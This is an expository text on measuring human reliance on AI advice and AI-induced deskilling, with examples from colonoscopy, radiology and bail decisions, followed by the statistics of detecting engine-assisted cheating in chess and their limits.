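Suppose a clinician agreed with the AI on 60 of 100 scans before the hospital bought it, and would still agree on 60 if the hospital had never bought it. After a year with the software, the clinician has become less careful and would agree on only 50 with the AI off. With the AI on, the two agree on 80. Compared with the clinician's choices with the AI off, the advice changes 30 of the 50 scans on which they would have disagreed, a switching rate of 60%. Compared with the choices the clinician would have made if the hospital had never bought the AI, the formula gives 20 out of 40, or 50%.

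Measuring reliance requires the switched-off choice, because reliance concerns the advice on the case at hand. A hospital that wants to know how buying the AI changed its diagnoses needs the never-introduced choice, because the ten matches lost to carelessness are part of that change.

Old records don't directly show what a person would decide now if the AI had never been introduced, or what they would decide if it were switched off. The records match the first choice only if the person would have stayed the same without the AI, which is unlikely for a resident in training. They match both choices only if, in addition, using the AI didn't change how the person decides.

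An experiment can measure both. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems and let about half of them, chosen at random, ask GPT-5 for help. They then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. On those three, the people who had lost the AI (the switched-off choice) solved 57%, and the people who never had it (the never-introduced choice) solved 74%.

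That gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. This removed weak participants from the unaided group but not those who had got their answers from the AI. A second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the unaided group 77%. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for direct answers solved 65%, but they chose to use it that way, so the AI may not explain all of their lower score. The session took about 15 minutes, and the unaided group had practised on 11 more problems by themselves. The result may therefore reflect missed practice and lower motivation more than lost skill, though the reason doesn't matter for a baseline.

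### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence from professionals concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed AI to spot these growths in late 2021. After installation, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study covers roughly three months before and three months after the installation, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI was installed.

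| Period | Colonoscopies | Share finding an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The AI seems to raise detection by 2.9 points compared with the days when it was off, but to lower it by 3.1 points compared with the old records. Neither difference is statistically significant. The 6-point fall between the two sets of unaided examinations is significant (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar fall may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in randomised trials, because doctors in the unaided arm may already have got used to working with it.

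The fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so adjustment could not fully account for the new caseload. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might just have changed their habits. Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating in a published exchange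 with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) and other correspondents.

Later studies have not found the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The uncertainty intervals for both experienced and inexperienced doctors rule out a fall in the odds as large as the Polish one, although the Polish study counted adenomas of any size.

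However, Pedersen and colleagues measured unaided performance after the AI was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A bad habit might disappear once the AI is gone, so the Polish arrangement is the relevant one for an analyst who wants to know how much doctors rely on an AI they currently use.

A Japanese hospital had a similar arrangement, with AI in half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, found no decline in the rooms without AI between 2021 and 2023. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. An analyst therefore has no good reason to assume either a loss of 6 points or no loss at all.

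### Why radiologists stopped rejecting the AI's findings

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a hospital system with unusually long records. Its data cover 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), starting in 2012 and signed by 389 radiologists. At different dates between August 2019 and July 2022, eight sites introduced an AI that flags suspected clots.

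In the first year, radiologists reported no clot in 30% of the cases where the AI had flagged one. By the second year this rate had fallen to 12%, and it then roughly levelled off. Radiologists may have started deferring to the AI, but they may also have become better at seeing the clots it flags, or the flagged scans may have become easier to read.

A radiologist rejects a flag if they would have disagreed alone and the advice does not change their mind. The rejection rate is therefore (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*), where *p* here is the chance of agreeing with a flag unaided. Many pairs of values give 30% and 12%, including these invented ones:

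| Explanation | Flags they would reject alone, first and second year | Switching rate, first and second year | Flags rejected, first and second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More deference | 40%, 40% | 25%, 70% | 30%, 12% |
| Better reading | 40%, 16% | 25%, 25% | 30%, 12% |
| Easier scans | 40%, 16% | 25%, 25% | 30%, 12% |

In the last row, the radiologists don't change. Working alone, they would reject 72% of the doubtful flags and 8% of the clear ones in both years. Half of the flags are doubtful in the first year, but only an eighth are in the second.

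Emergency departments supplied 56% of scans before the AI and 75% afterwards. This shift can explain very little of the fall, because radiologists rejected similar shares of flags on emergency scans (15.9%) and other scans (17.2%), and the fall also appears among emergency scans alone. Other changes are harder to rule out. The COVID-19 pandemic began about half a year after the first sites adopted the AI, and some sites joined only later. The group of radiologists also changed, as only 107 of the 187 who signed reports after the AI arrived had also signed reports before.

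#### What a baseline for each radiologist could separate

A person model for each radiologist would account for turnover, because it compares each radiologist with their own past decisions, and for easier scans if the recorded facts show which scans are easy. It would then predict that radiologists deciding alone would reject 40% of flags in the first year and 16% in the second, and would correctly give a switching rate of 25% in both years.

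A model fitted to decisions from before 2019 could not be used to distinguish a radiologist who defers to the AI from one who has become better at reading scans. It reproduces the radiologist's old skill, so in either case it would predict 40% in both years and give a second-year switching rate of 70%. If the radiologist learned to see those clots from the AI, that rate fairly measures what the AI's arrival changed, but not how much the radiologist relies on its advice today.

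Even a perfect baseline would not explain *why* the switching rate had risen. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned how often the AI is right, stopped checking (automation bias), or responded to hospital incentives to avoid missed diagnoses. Telling justified trust from the other two causes requires knowing which flags were correct, and the study's follow-up scans are only a weak guide. Under 4% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Among rescanned patients whose flag the radiologist had first rejected, the radiologist and the AI agreed that the new scan showed no clot in 65% of cases and a clot in 31%. But a clot can form or dissolve between the two scans.

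The AI flagged 10.7% of scans. If radiologists had accepted 18 more of every 100 flags and nothing else had changed, they would have diagnosed clots in about 1.9 more of every 100 scans. But they diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the AI and 10.3% afterwards. Either the AI changed few diagnoses, or radiologists also became less likely to report clots that it had not flagged.

The baseline would be difficult to build. The 309 radiologists active before the AI signed an average of 175 scans each, of which about 18 showed a clot, so most models would need heavy pooling of data across radiologists. The AI's answers are also missing for scans made before it arrived, so the analyst would have to predict diagnoses from the patient's chart, although the radiologist and the AI both use the image. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say they are still working on estimating the AI's causal effects,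 using the staggered rollout and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists.

### Old decisions that were not unaided

The hospital's early records predate its AI for detecting clots. In Kentucky, however, judges were already receiving risk predictions before a bail reform in June 2011, so records from before the reform can look unaided when they are not. Albright (2025) studied this reform in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. It added recommendations against money bail for defendants whose predicted risk was low or moderate, and it required judges to consider the predictions.

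A person model fitted to the earlier decisions would therefore predict what a judge does with a risk prediction but no recommendation. Say a judge would avoid money bail in 40% of moderate-risk cases with no tool, 50% with the prediction alone, and 70% with both the prediction and the recommendation. The switching rate calculated from the old records is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 40%, which correctly measures the effect of adding the recommendation. The switching rate for the whole tool, compared with no tool, is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 50%.

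Judges can ignore a prediction, so Albright estimated how often they had used it. At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the label changes but the recommendation does not. Defendants just above and just below the boundary are otherwise alike, so a jump in judges' decisions there shows that the label influenced them. By comparing the jumps before and after June 2011, Albright estimated that judges had used the labels in about 80% of the earlier cases. After adjusting for this, Albright found that the recommendations themselves increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

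A score's cut-off can also help test whether someone's old decisions were unaided. If a court says its judges never saw a score, but their decisions change abruptly at its cut-off, they probably did see it. A smooth pattern is less conclusive, because a judge might use the score without regard to the cut-off. Analysts should also check when each earlier tool was introduced, since a hospital may have used older detection software for years before buying the AI under study.

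### Changes that a model can absorb

Old records can still predict a person's decisions when the mix of cases changes, as long as the person treats each kind of case as before. In the fitted bail rule, a defendant with a violent charge and one missed court date has a 62% chance of cash bail, and one with neither has a 12% chance. If the more serious cases rise from 40% to 70% of the total, the same rule's expected rate of cash bail rises from 32% to 47%. An analyst who used the judge's old overall rate as the baseline would mistake this increase for an effect of the AI.

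Using a separate baseline for each person also keeps a change in who does the work from being mistaken for a change in individual performance. In the Norwegian study, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using AI and 36.3% after giving it up. Most of this increase came from a change in who performed the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest rates before the AI performed 44% of the earlier examinations and only 12% of the later ones. If every doctor had kept their earlier rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%.

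A person model can predict decisions on a new mix of cases only if the old records contain enough cases of each kind. A model fitted to scans from before August 2019 cannot have learned how a radiologist reads the scans of COVID-19 patients. It will still produce a probability for those scans, but only as a guess based on scans of other patients.

Changes in law, staffing levels or personal practice alter how the person responds to the same facts. Suppose a new law discourages cash bail and lowers the constant in the judge's rule from −2 to −3. For a defendant with a violent charge and one missed date, the chance of release without a deposit rises from 38% to 62%. If the AI recommends release for all such defendants and the judge ignores the recommendations, the old rule gives a switching rate of (0.62 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or 39%, when the true rate is zero.

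An analyst can adjust for some of these changes if similar ones occurred during the period the old records cover. For example, the average radiologist's monthly load of lung scans was 5.3 before the AI and 10.4 after. If the old records include busy and quiet months, the analyst can add workload to the model and learn how each radiologist's reports change with it. The analyst can't learn the effect of a new law this way, because the old records all predate it.

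Using only recent decisions leaves less time for the person to have changed, but it provides fewer cases to learn from. It also doesn't account for changes that began when the AI arrived.

### Checking whether the baseline still holds

Four checks can show whether an old record still works as a baseline. Each tests different premises of the method.

#### A placebo period

A *placebo period* is a time before the AI was introduced to which the analyst applies the whole method as if the AI had been in use. For example, a hospital might have introduced its AI in January 2022 and have records from 2017.

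1. Fit the person model to a clinician's decisions from 2017 to 2020.
2. Run the AI on the scans from 2021, when the clinician could not see its answers.
3. Calculate the agreement rate, the predicted baseline and the switching rate for 2021.

If a clinician reads scans without seeing the AI's answers, the true switching rate is zero. But if the clinician's answers match the AI's on 72% of scans and the model predicted 66%, the method estimates a switching rate of 6/34, or 18%. The clinician may have changed since the old records were made, or the clinician and the AI may both have information that the model lacks.

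To find out which, the analyst can repeat the calculation on randomly chosen scans from 2017 to 2020 that were left out when fitting the model. These scans come from the same period as the ones used to fit it, so the clinician has had no time to change between the two sets. If the false switching rate is still about 18%, shared information is the likely cause. If it drops to zero, the clinician's way of deciding probably changed in 2021. The placebo period tests the premise that the person has not changed. Together with the random sample, it also tests the premise that the model's errors are unrelated to the advice.

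Passing a placebo test is weak evidence when there are few cases. With 400 scans, the placebo estimate would have a margin of error of about 13 points even if the baseline were exactly right. The gap between the fitting and test periods should also be as long as in the real analysis. By 2024, the three largest sites of the lung study had used the AI for five years, and an analyst would learn little about five years of change from a one-year placebo test. Because the hospital's records begin in 2012, an analyst could fit models to the first two years and test them on 2018 and 2019, at least for radiologists who stayed that long.

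A placebo period cannot detect the effect of an older tool that was in use throughout, or of other changes that came at the same time as the AI. The Polish doctors might have passed a placebo test for the summer of 2021 but still had a misleading baseline that winter.

#### The AI's answers on old cases

Running the AI on old cases also gives the unaided agreement rate without using a person model. Where the correct diagnosis later became known, the analyst should count agreement separately for right and wrong answers. Comparing these counts with the person model's predictions tests the assumption that the model's errors are unrelated to the advice. A large gap would often mean that the data leave out something the person acted on.

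In the lung study, this would show what share of the AI's flags radiologists disagreed with before they could see them. If that share were 40%, the first-year rejection rate of 30% would imply a switching rate of 25%. If it were 30%, radiologists in the first year might have been ignoring the AI altogether. However, the developer may have trained the AI on some of the hospital's old scans. The AI would then be right unusually often on those scans, which would make its agreement with the radiologists misleadingly high.

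#### Occasional cases with the AI off

Only new unaided decisions can show what a person would now decide without AI. When the hospital hides the AI's answers for a random sample of cases, it should store them for later comparison and switch off anything else the AI does in those cases. The system in the lung study moves flagged scans to the top of the queue, so a radiologist could guess the hidden answer from a scan's position.

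This is the most direct test of whether the person has changed, and it would separate explanations that old records cannot. If radiologists in the second year still rejected 40% of the hidden flags, the fall to 12% would be due to deference. If they rejected 16%, either they had become better readers or the scans had become easier, and a model that accounts for the caseload could distinguish the two.

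Tejeda and colleagues could mix aided and unaided photographs freely, but a hospital has to justify withholding help from patients. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly work with the AI off to preserve their skills, and that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. Such audits would also supply the necessary data if the hospital chose the cases at random. Even then, doctors would know when the AI was off, and might concentrate harder than they would if they had forgotten about it.

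Since the AI flags about one scan in nine, estimating a 40% rejection rate to within 10 points takes roughly 900 scans with the AI off. A hospital system could collect them in a few months, but a radiologist who reads ten scans a month with the AI off would need more than seven years.

#### Sites that have not yet adopted the AI

Sites still waiting for the AI show how unaided decisions change over time. The analyst fits person models at those sites, uses the adopting sites' start date, and calculates a switching rate against AI answers that nobody there saw. Any apparent reliance must come from errors in the method. This tests the premise that people have not changed, but only for changes that affect all sites, such as a new law or a pandemic. If the two groups of sites are similar, the waiting sites also help to estimate what people would have chosen if the AI had never been introduced.

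*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a trial in which the US Veterans Health Administration supplied AI to 42 randomly chosen facilities and gave 97 others a random "deployment date" but no AI. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI. It fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, so the average rate without AI had barely changed.

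Individual doctors' detection rates moved much more. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, 20% of the doctors at control facilities who started with a detection rate below 40% later reached that level without any AI, compared with 55% at facilities with AI. Some of the control doctors may have improved, and others had probably just been unlucky in the earlier period. Anyone who treated the old rates as fixed would have credited an AI with both kinds of change.

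The staggered rollout in the lung study provides waiting sites, but they are not ideal. The three largest sites, with 75% of the scans, all adopted the AI within two weeks of each other in 2019, so any comparison depends on smaller hospitals. Many radiologists also worked at more than one site, so the sites' separate counts add up to 777, twice the actual number of radiologists. Someone reading scans at a hospital without the AI may therefore have been using it at another hospital that same month. Their decisions at the hospital without it could help show what they do when the AI is off, but would not show what they would have done if it had never arrived.

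## Deciding whether one particular person relied on the AI

A hospital may want to know whether one particular radiologist relies on an AI. This is harder than measuring how much its radiologists rely on it as a group, because there is far less data and errors can't cancel out across people. Chess officials have long faced the same problem in detecting players who secretly consult an *engine*, a program much stronger than any human. Such a player will choose the engine's moves more often than an honest player of the same strength.

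Evidence that somebody in a group cheated may not be enough to convict any one person. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who tests players for cheating for FIDE, the International Chess Federation, gives an example in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (2024). He imagines a 500-player tournament where three players each get a result that an honest player would get about once in 5,000 tries. If all 500 were honest, this would happen at about one tournament in 6,500, so somebody probably cheated. But Regan would not convict any of the three on this evidence.

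### A probability for every legal move

Regan's method starts with an engine's value for each legal move, measured in pawns. Let *d* be the difference between a move's value and that of the best move, after a scaling that shrinks differences when one side is far ahead. If the player has a probability *p*₁ of choosing the best move, the probability of choosing any other move is *p*₁ raised to the power *r*, where

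*r* = exp[(*d* / sensitivity)^consistency].

The probabilities must sum to 1, which determines *p*₁. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) introduced the two skill parameters. A lower sensitivity value means the player notices smaller differences between moves, and a higher consistency value means the player makes fewer bad mistakes. Later versions add a third parameter, related to depth of thinking.

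According to *Computer move?*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, a player with a sensitivity of 0.082 and a consistency of 0.515 performs at a rating of 2700, near the very top. If such a player has only two sensible moves and the second is 0.1 pawns worse, *r* is 3.0 and the chance of playing the best move is 68%. If the second is half a pawn worse, the chance rises to 86%. If five moves are equally good, each has about a 20% chance of being played.

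The parameters come from the player's Elo rating, a number that summarises past results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% of the points. Regan fitted the parameters to games played in person by people at each rating level, so two players with the same rating get the same predictions. But players with similar results can have different styles. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first place at a tournament in 1979, and in Regan's analysis of their games, Karpov had better sensitivity and Tal had better consistency.

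The personal chess models described earlier would capture more of a player's style, but the rating-based model only has to predict a total. It predicts that total reasonably well, even though *Data Science Lessons From a Predictive Chess Model* (Regan, 2023) notes that people capture pieces and move their knights far more often than the model predicts.

Adding up *p*₁ over all the positions gives the expected number of matches with the engine. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the test as

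*z* = (actual matches − expected matches) / √[sum of *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)].

The denominator is the standard deviation that the count would have if every move were an independent, weighted coin toss. But successive moves often belong to one plan, so the true variation is larger. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, lowers *z* by 10% to 15% to allow for this. He determined the adjustment from millions of trials with artificial players, each assembled from real people's games.

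### Forced moves in the 2006 title match

During the 2006 world chess championship match, Veselin Topalov's manager, Danailov (2006), published a list of how often Topalov's opponent, Vladimir Kramnik, had played the first choice of the engine Fritz 9. According to the list, Kramnik did so in the second game on 40 of the 46 moves after the opening, or 87%.

Regan ran the engine himself and found an 85% match for that game (*Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess*, 2006). But 25 of the 46 moves were basically forced, meaning almost any strong player would have chosen them. In the third game, Topalov matched the engine more often than Kramnik did.

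Some invented probabilities show how much forced moves matter. If Kramnik had a 55% chance of matching the engine on every move, 39 matches out of 46 would give a *z* of 4.1. If the chance were 95% on the 25 forced moves and 55% on the other 21, the expected number of matches would rise from 25 to 35, and *z* would fall to 1.5.

In *Rybka Game 2 done*, Buczyna (2006) tested the same game with another engine and found that 30 of Kramnik's last 32 moves matched the engine's. He still considered the rate very high after removing forced moves and ties, and wanted to compare it with Kramnik's usual endgame play. A person model would make that comparison. Regan concluded that there was no decisive statistical evidence of cheating, but added that this did not rule it out.

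### When the rating is out of date

Suppose a player faces 250 positions over nine games and is expected, given their rating, to match the engine's move 55% of the time. The expected number of matches is 137.5, with a standard deviation of √(250 × 0.55 × 0.45), or 7.9. If the player matches the engine 157 times, *z* is 19.5/7.9, or about 2.5. An honest player with the same rating would match the engine at least this often in about one of every 150 sets of 250 positions.

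If the player has improved since earning that rating, and the true expected match rate is 58%, then the expected number of matches is 145 and *z* is only about 1.5. An honest player would reach a *z* that high about once in 16 tries.

An error of 3 percentage points in the baseline adds 7.5 unexplained matches over 250 positions and 30 over 1,000. The variation due to luck only doubles, because it grows with the square root of the number of positions. An error of *e* in the baseline therefore raises *z* by about

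*e* × √*n* / √[*p*(1 − *p*)],

where *n* is the number of positions and *p* is the expected agreement rate. The table shows what happens to an honest player who matches the engine 58% of the time when the analyst expects 55%.

| Positions | Extra matches due to the wrong baseline | Standard deviation due to luck | Average *z* | Chance that *z* exceeds 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 1.0 | 6% |
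| 1,000 | 30 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 28% |
| 4,000 | 120 | 31.5 | 3.8 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 49.7 | 6.0 | Over 99% |

With the right baseline, the chance in the last column would be 0.6% in every row. When the baseline is wrong, collecting more data makes a false finding more likely and more convincing, although more data normally protects people from false findings. Regan warns of this problem for people who play more than 300 games in half a year of weekly online tournaments. Over 300 games with 28 positions each, the 3-point error would give an honest player an average *z* of 5.5.

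An analyst can limit the damage by including the baseline's uncertainty in the test. If the baseline has a standard error of *b*, the formula becomes

*z* = (actual matches − expected matches) / √[*np*(1 − *p*) + *n*²*b*²].

With *b* at 3 points, the player with 157 matches gets a *z* of 1.8 instead of 2.5, and the average in the table's last row falls from 6.0 to 1.0. *z* can no longer exceed the excess agreement divided by *b*, however long the record is. An excess of 8 points can therefore give a *z* of 5 only if the baseline's standard error is at most 1.6 points.

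Ratings can be very wrong, especially for children and teenagers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, official tournaments stopped, and many young players kept improving while their ratings stayed the same. *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023) discusses Velpula Sarayu, whose official rating was 1845 when Regan's formula estimated her strength at 2398. The gap had led some people to suspect her of cheating.

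Regan's formula adds points for each month since a young player's rating stopped being reliable. The adjusted players often make up more than half of a large tournament, so he can check the formula against the whole field. If honest players' scores are too high on average, the adjustment is too small. This check works as long as most of the field is not cheating.

### How high a score is enough

An honest player has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of a *z* of 4 or more. The probability that a player with such a score cheated also depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that as few as 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person. Among 10,000 players, there would then be one cheat and about 0.3 honest players who reach 4 by luck, so the odds that a player with that score cheated are about 3 to 1. Online, where he puts the rate at around 1 in 100, the odds are about 300 to 1.

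Regan wants odds of at least 100 to 1, so he requires a *z* of 5 or more to establish cheating in an in-person game without other evidence. FIDE accepts a *z* of 2.5 if there is also evidence from the playing site, such as a hidden phone (Regan, 2024, *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*). TIME reported in 2022 that FIDE had never penalised a player on statistics alone.

These odds assume that every cheat would score 4 or more. If only a tenth would, the odds fall to 0.3 to 1 in person and 30 to 1 online, because the definition of *z* fixes the rate at which honest players score that high at 1 in 32,000. Regan argues that the odds would stay the same, because a less sensitive test would also flag fewer honest players, but that contradicts the fixed rate.

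#### Testing many people, or one person many times

At a tournament with 500 honest players, about three will have a *z* above 2.5. An honest player who enters 25 tournaments a year has a 14% chance of exceeding 2.5 at least once. Regan counts about 100,000 results a year at notable events, so even a *z* of 4 should occur about three times a year without any cheating.

Older chess games can also serve as a rough placebo test, since players in earlier decades had almost no way to get useful engine help. Oxera describes a 2015 study by Barnes and Hernandez-Castro that analysed 120,000 games from before 2005 and found that Regan's system would have flagged at least 92 players as suspicious. How many of them would have been flagged by luck alone depends on the threshold and the number of tests.

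Choosing which games to test after seeing the results causes the same problem in a less obvious way. In 2023, Kramnik questioned how Hikaru Nakamura had scored 45.5 points in 46 online games. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, calculate that Nakamura had a 2.9% chance of winning 45 of 46 games against opponents of that strength. The chance that he was innocent also depends on how common cheating is. If a cheat would be certain to produce such a run, that chance is 99.65% when one player in 10,000 cheats and 93.5% when one in 500 does.

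Nakamura objected that Kramnik had picked the run of 46 games from more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues reject the objection on the principle that only the observed data matter, but the observed data include the other games. All the games together would make up about 76 separate blocks of 46, so about two blocks as good as this one should occur by chance if the opponents were similar throughout.

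In July 2026, FIDE banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, for how he had publicised allegations against other players. FIDE did not judge his statistical method because it lacked a full account of how the method worked.

Officials who want to monitor a player continuously need a test that allows for repeated checks. Turk and Polson propose a running score that starts at 1 and is multiplied after each game by a factor that averages at most 1 for honest players. An honest player's score then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often officials check it. But this guarantee also depends on a correct baseline, and Turk and Polson warn that a player who improves honestly can come under suspicion.

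### Help on only a few moves

In September 2022, world chess champion Magnus Carlsen lost to 19-year-old Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis, withdrew from the tournament and implied that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted to cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person.

Regan tested Niemann's games from the Sinquefield Cup and 13 other in-person tournaments and found no statistical evidence of cheating. His analysis did indicate cheating in 32 to 55 online games, according to TarjeiJS's *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling*. Chess.com, which published that article and was a party to the dispute, had put the number at more than 100.

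The negative result for in-person games rules out heavy use of an engine much more firmly than occasional use. Regan estimates that a player would have to cheat on about three moves per game, over six to nine games, for his method to have a fair chance of detecting it. In the earlier example of 250 positions, cheating on one move in each of nine games adds at most 9 matches, which raises *z* by 1.1. Cheating on three moves per game adds at most 27, which raises *z* by 3.4. But if the player picked at random which moves to cheat on, 55% of them would have matched the engine anyway, so cheating would add only about 12 matches and raise *z* by 1.5.

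Getting help with even one move can improve a player's results. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) found that in games between two weakened engines, one well-chosen move from a much stronger engine raised the average score from about 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82.

FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* reports that investigators found no evidence that Niemann cheated in person, but that FIDE's ethics commission considered Carlsen's suspicion reasonable given Niemann's online record. The commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing. It also accepted his argument that statistics are very unlikely to reveal help on a single move at this level (Schulz, 2023, *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros*).

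A careful cheat could use an engine in difficult positions and deliberately play worse in easy ones, leaving the number of moves that match the engine's unchanged. Turk and Polson simulated this by rearranging honest games so that the best moves fell in the hardest positions, and Regan's *z* did not change. A measure of whether good moves tended to follow difficult positions ranked the rearranged game as more suspicious in about 75% of comparisons. However, their method could not detect help on five or fewer of the 40 moves in each game, even over 40 games, and they tested it only on simulated players.

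### What carries over to judges and clinicians

Judges and clinicians use AI openly, and most of them probably rely on it to some extent. A high *z* shows only that a clinician's switching rate is above zero, but the hospital usually wants to know how large it is. If a clinician agrees with the AI on 157 of 250 cases and would have agreed on 55% anyway, the switching rate is 17%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 31%. If the baseline has a standard error of 3 points, the interval widens to between 0% and 34%. With the same percentages over 10,000 cases, *z* would be almost 16, but the switching rate would still be 17%.

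A hospital that screens its staff for heavy reliance should compare each person's switching rate with an acceptable rate instead of zero. It also has to allow for the number of people it tests. Among 300 clinicians whose true rate is exactly the acceptable one, about two would have an observed rate at least 2.5 standard deviations above it by chance.

Most clinicians make too few comparable decisions to support a strong finding. Someone who would agree with the AI in 80% of cases anyway, and switches to its answer in a fifth of the others, agrees with it in 84%. Even if the baseline of 80% is known exactly, it takes 625 cases on average to reach a *z* of 2.5 and 2,500 to reach 5. The average radiologist in the lung study had far fewer cases on record.

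There is also no equivalent of the Elo rating. Chess players earn ratings by playing one another, and an engine can evaluate every move available to them. Regan and Haworth say their method can transfer to other choices whose options have authoritative values. Some diagnoses come close, because later tests reveal the right answer. But the options in a bail decision have no agreed values for rating a judge, so the analyst has to rely on the judge's earlier decisions, pooled with those of colleagues.

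Another advantage of the chess model is that it already accounts for strong players and engines independently finding the same good moves, because Regan fitted it to how often people match the engine. A person model fitted only to a clinician's diagnoses doesn't account for the clinician and the AI independently reaching the same diagnosis.

Open use allows a better test than any available in chess, because a hospital can turn the AI off for some of a clinician's cases, chosen at random. With 250 cases with the AI on, 250 with it off, and the same rates of 62.8% and 55%, *z* would be about 1.8 instead of 2.5, because the baseline would also be an estimate. However, the baseline would no longer depend on old records.

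Computer logs can add evidence about how someone reached a decision, such as how long a radiologist looked at each scan. Regan combines two independent scores of equal weight by adding them and dividing by √2, so an agreement score of 2.5 and a reading-time score of 2.5 would give about 3.5. The scores are independent only if nothing other than reliance on the AI affects both. A radiologist who has become more skilled may read scans faster and also agree with an accurate AI more often. Combining the scores would then strengthen the false impression that the radiologist relied on the AI.
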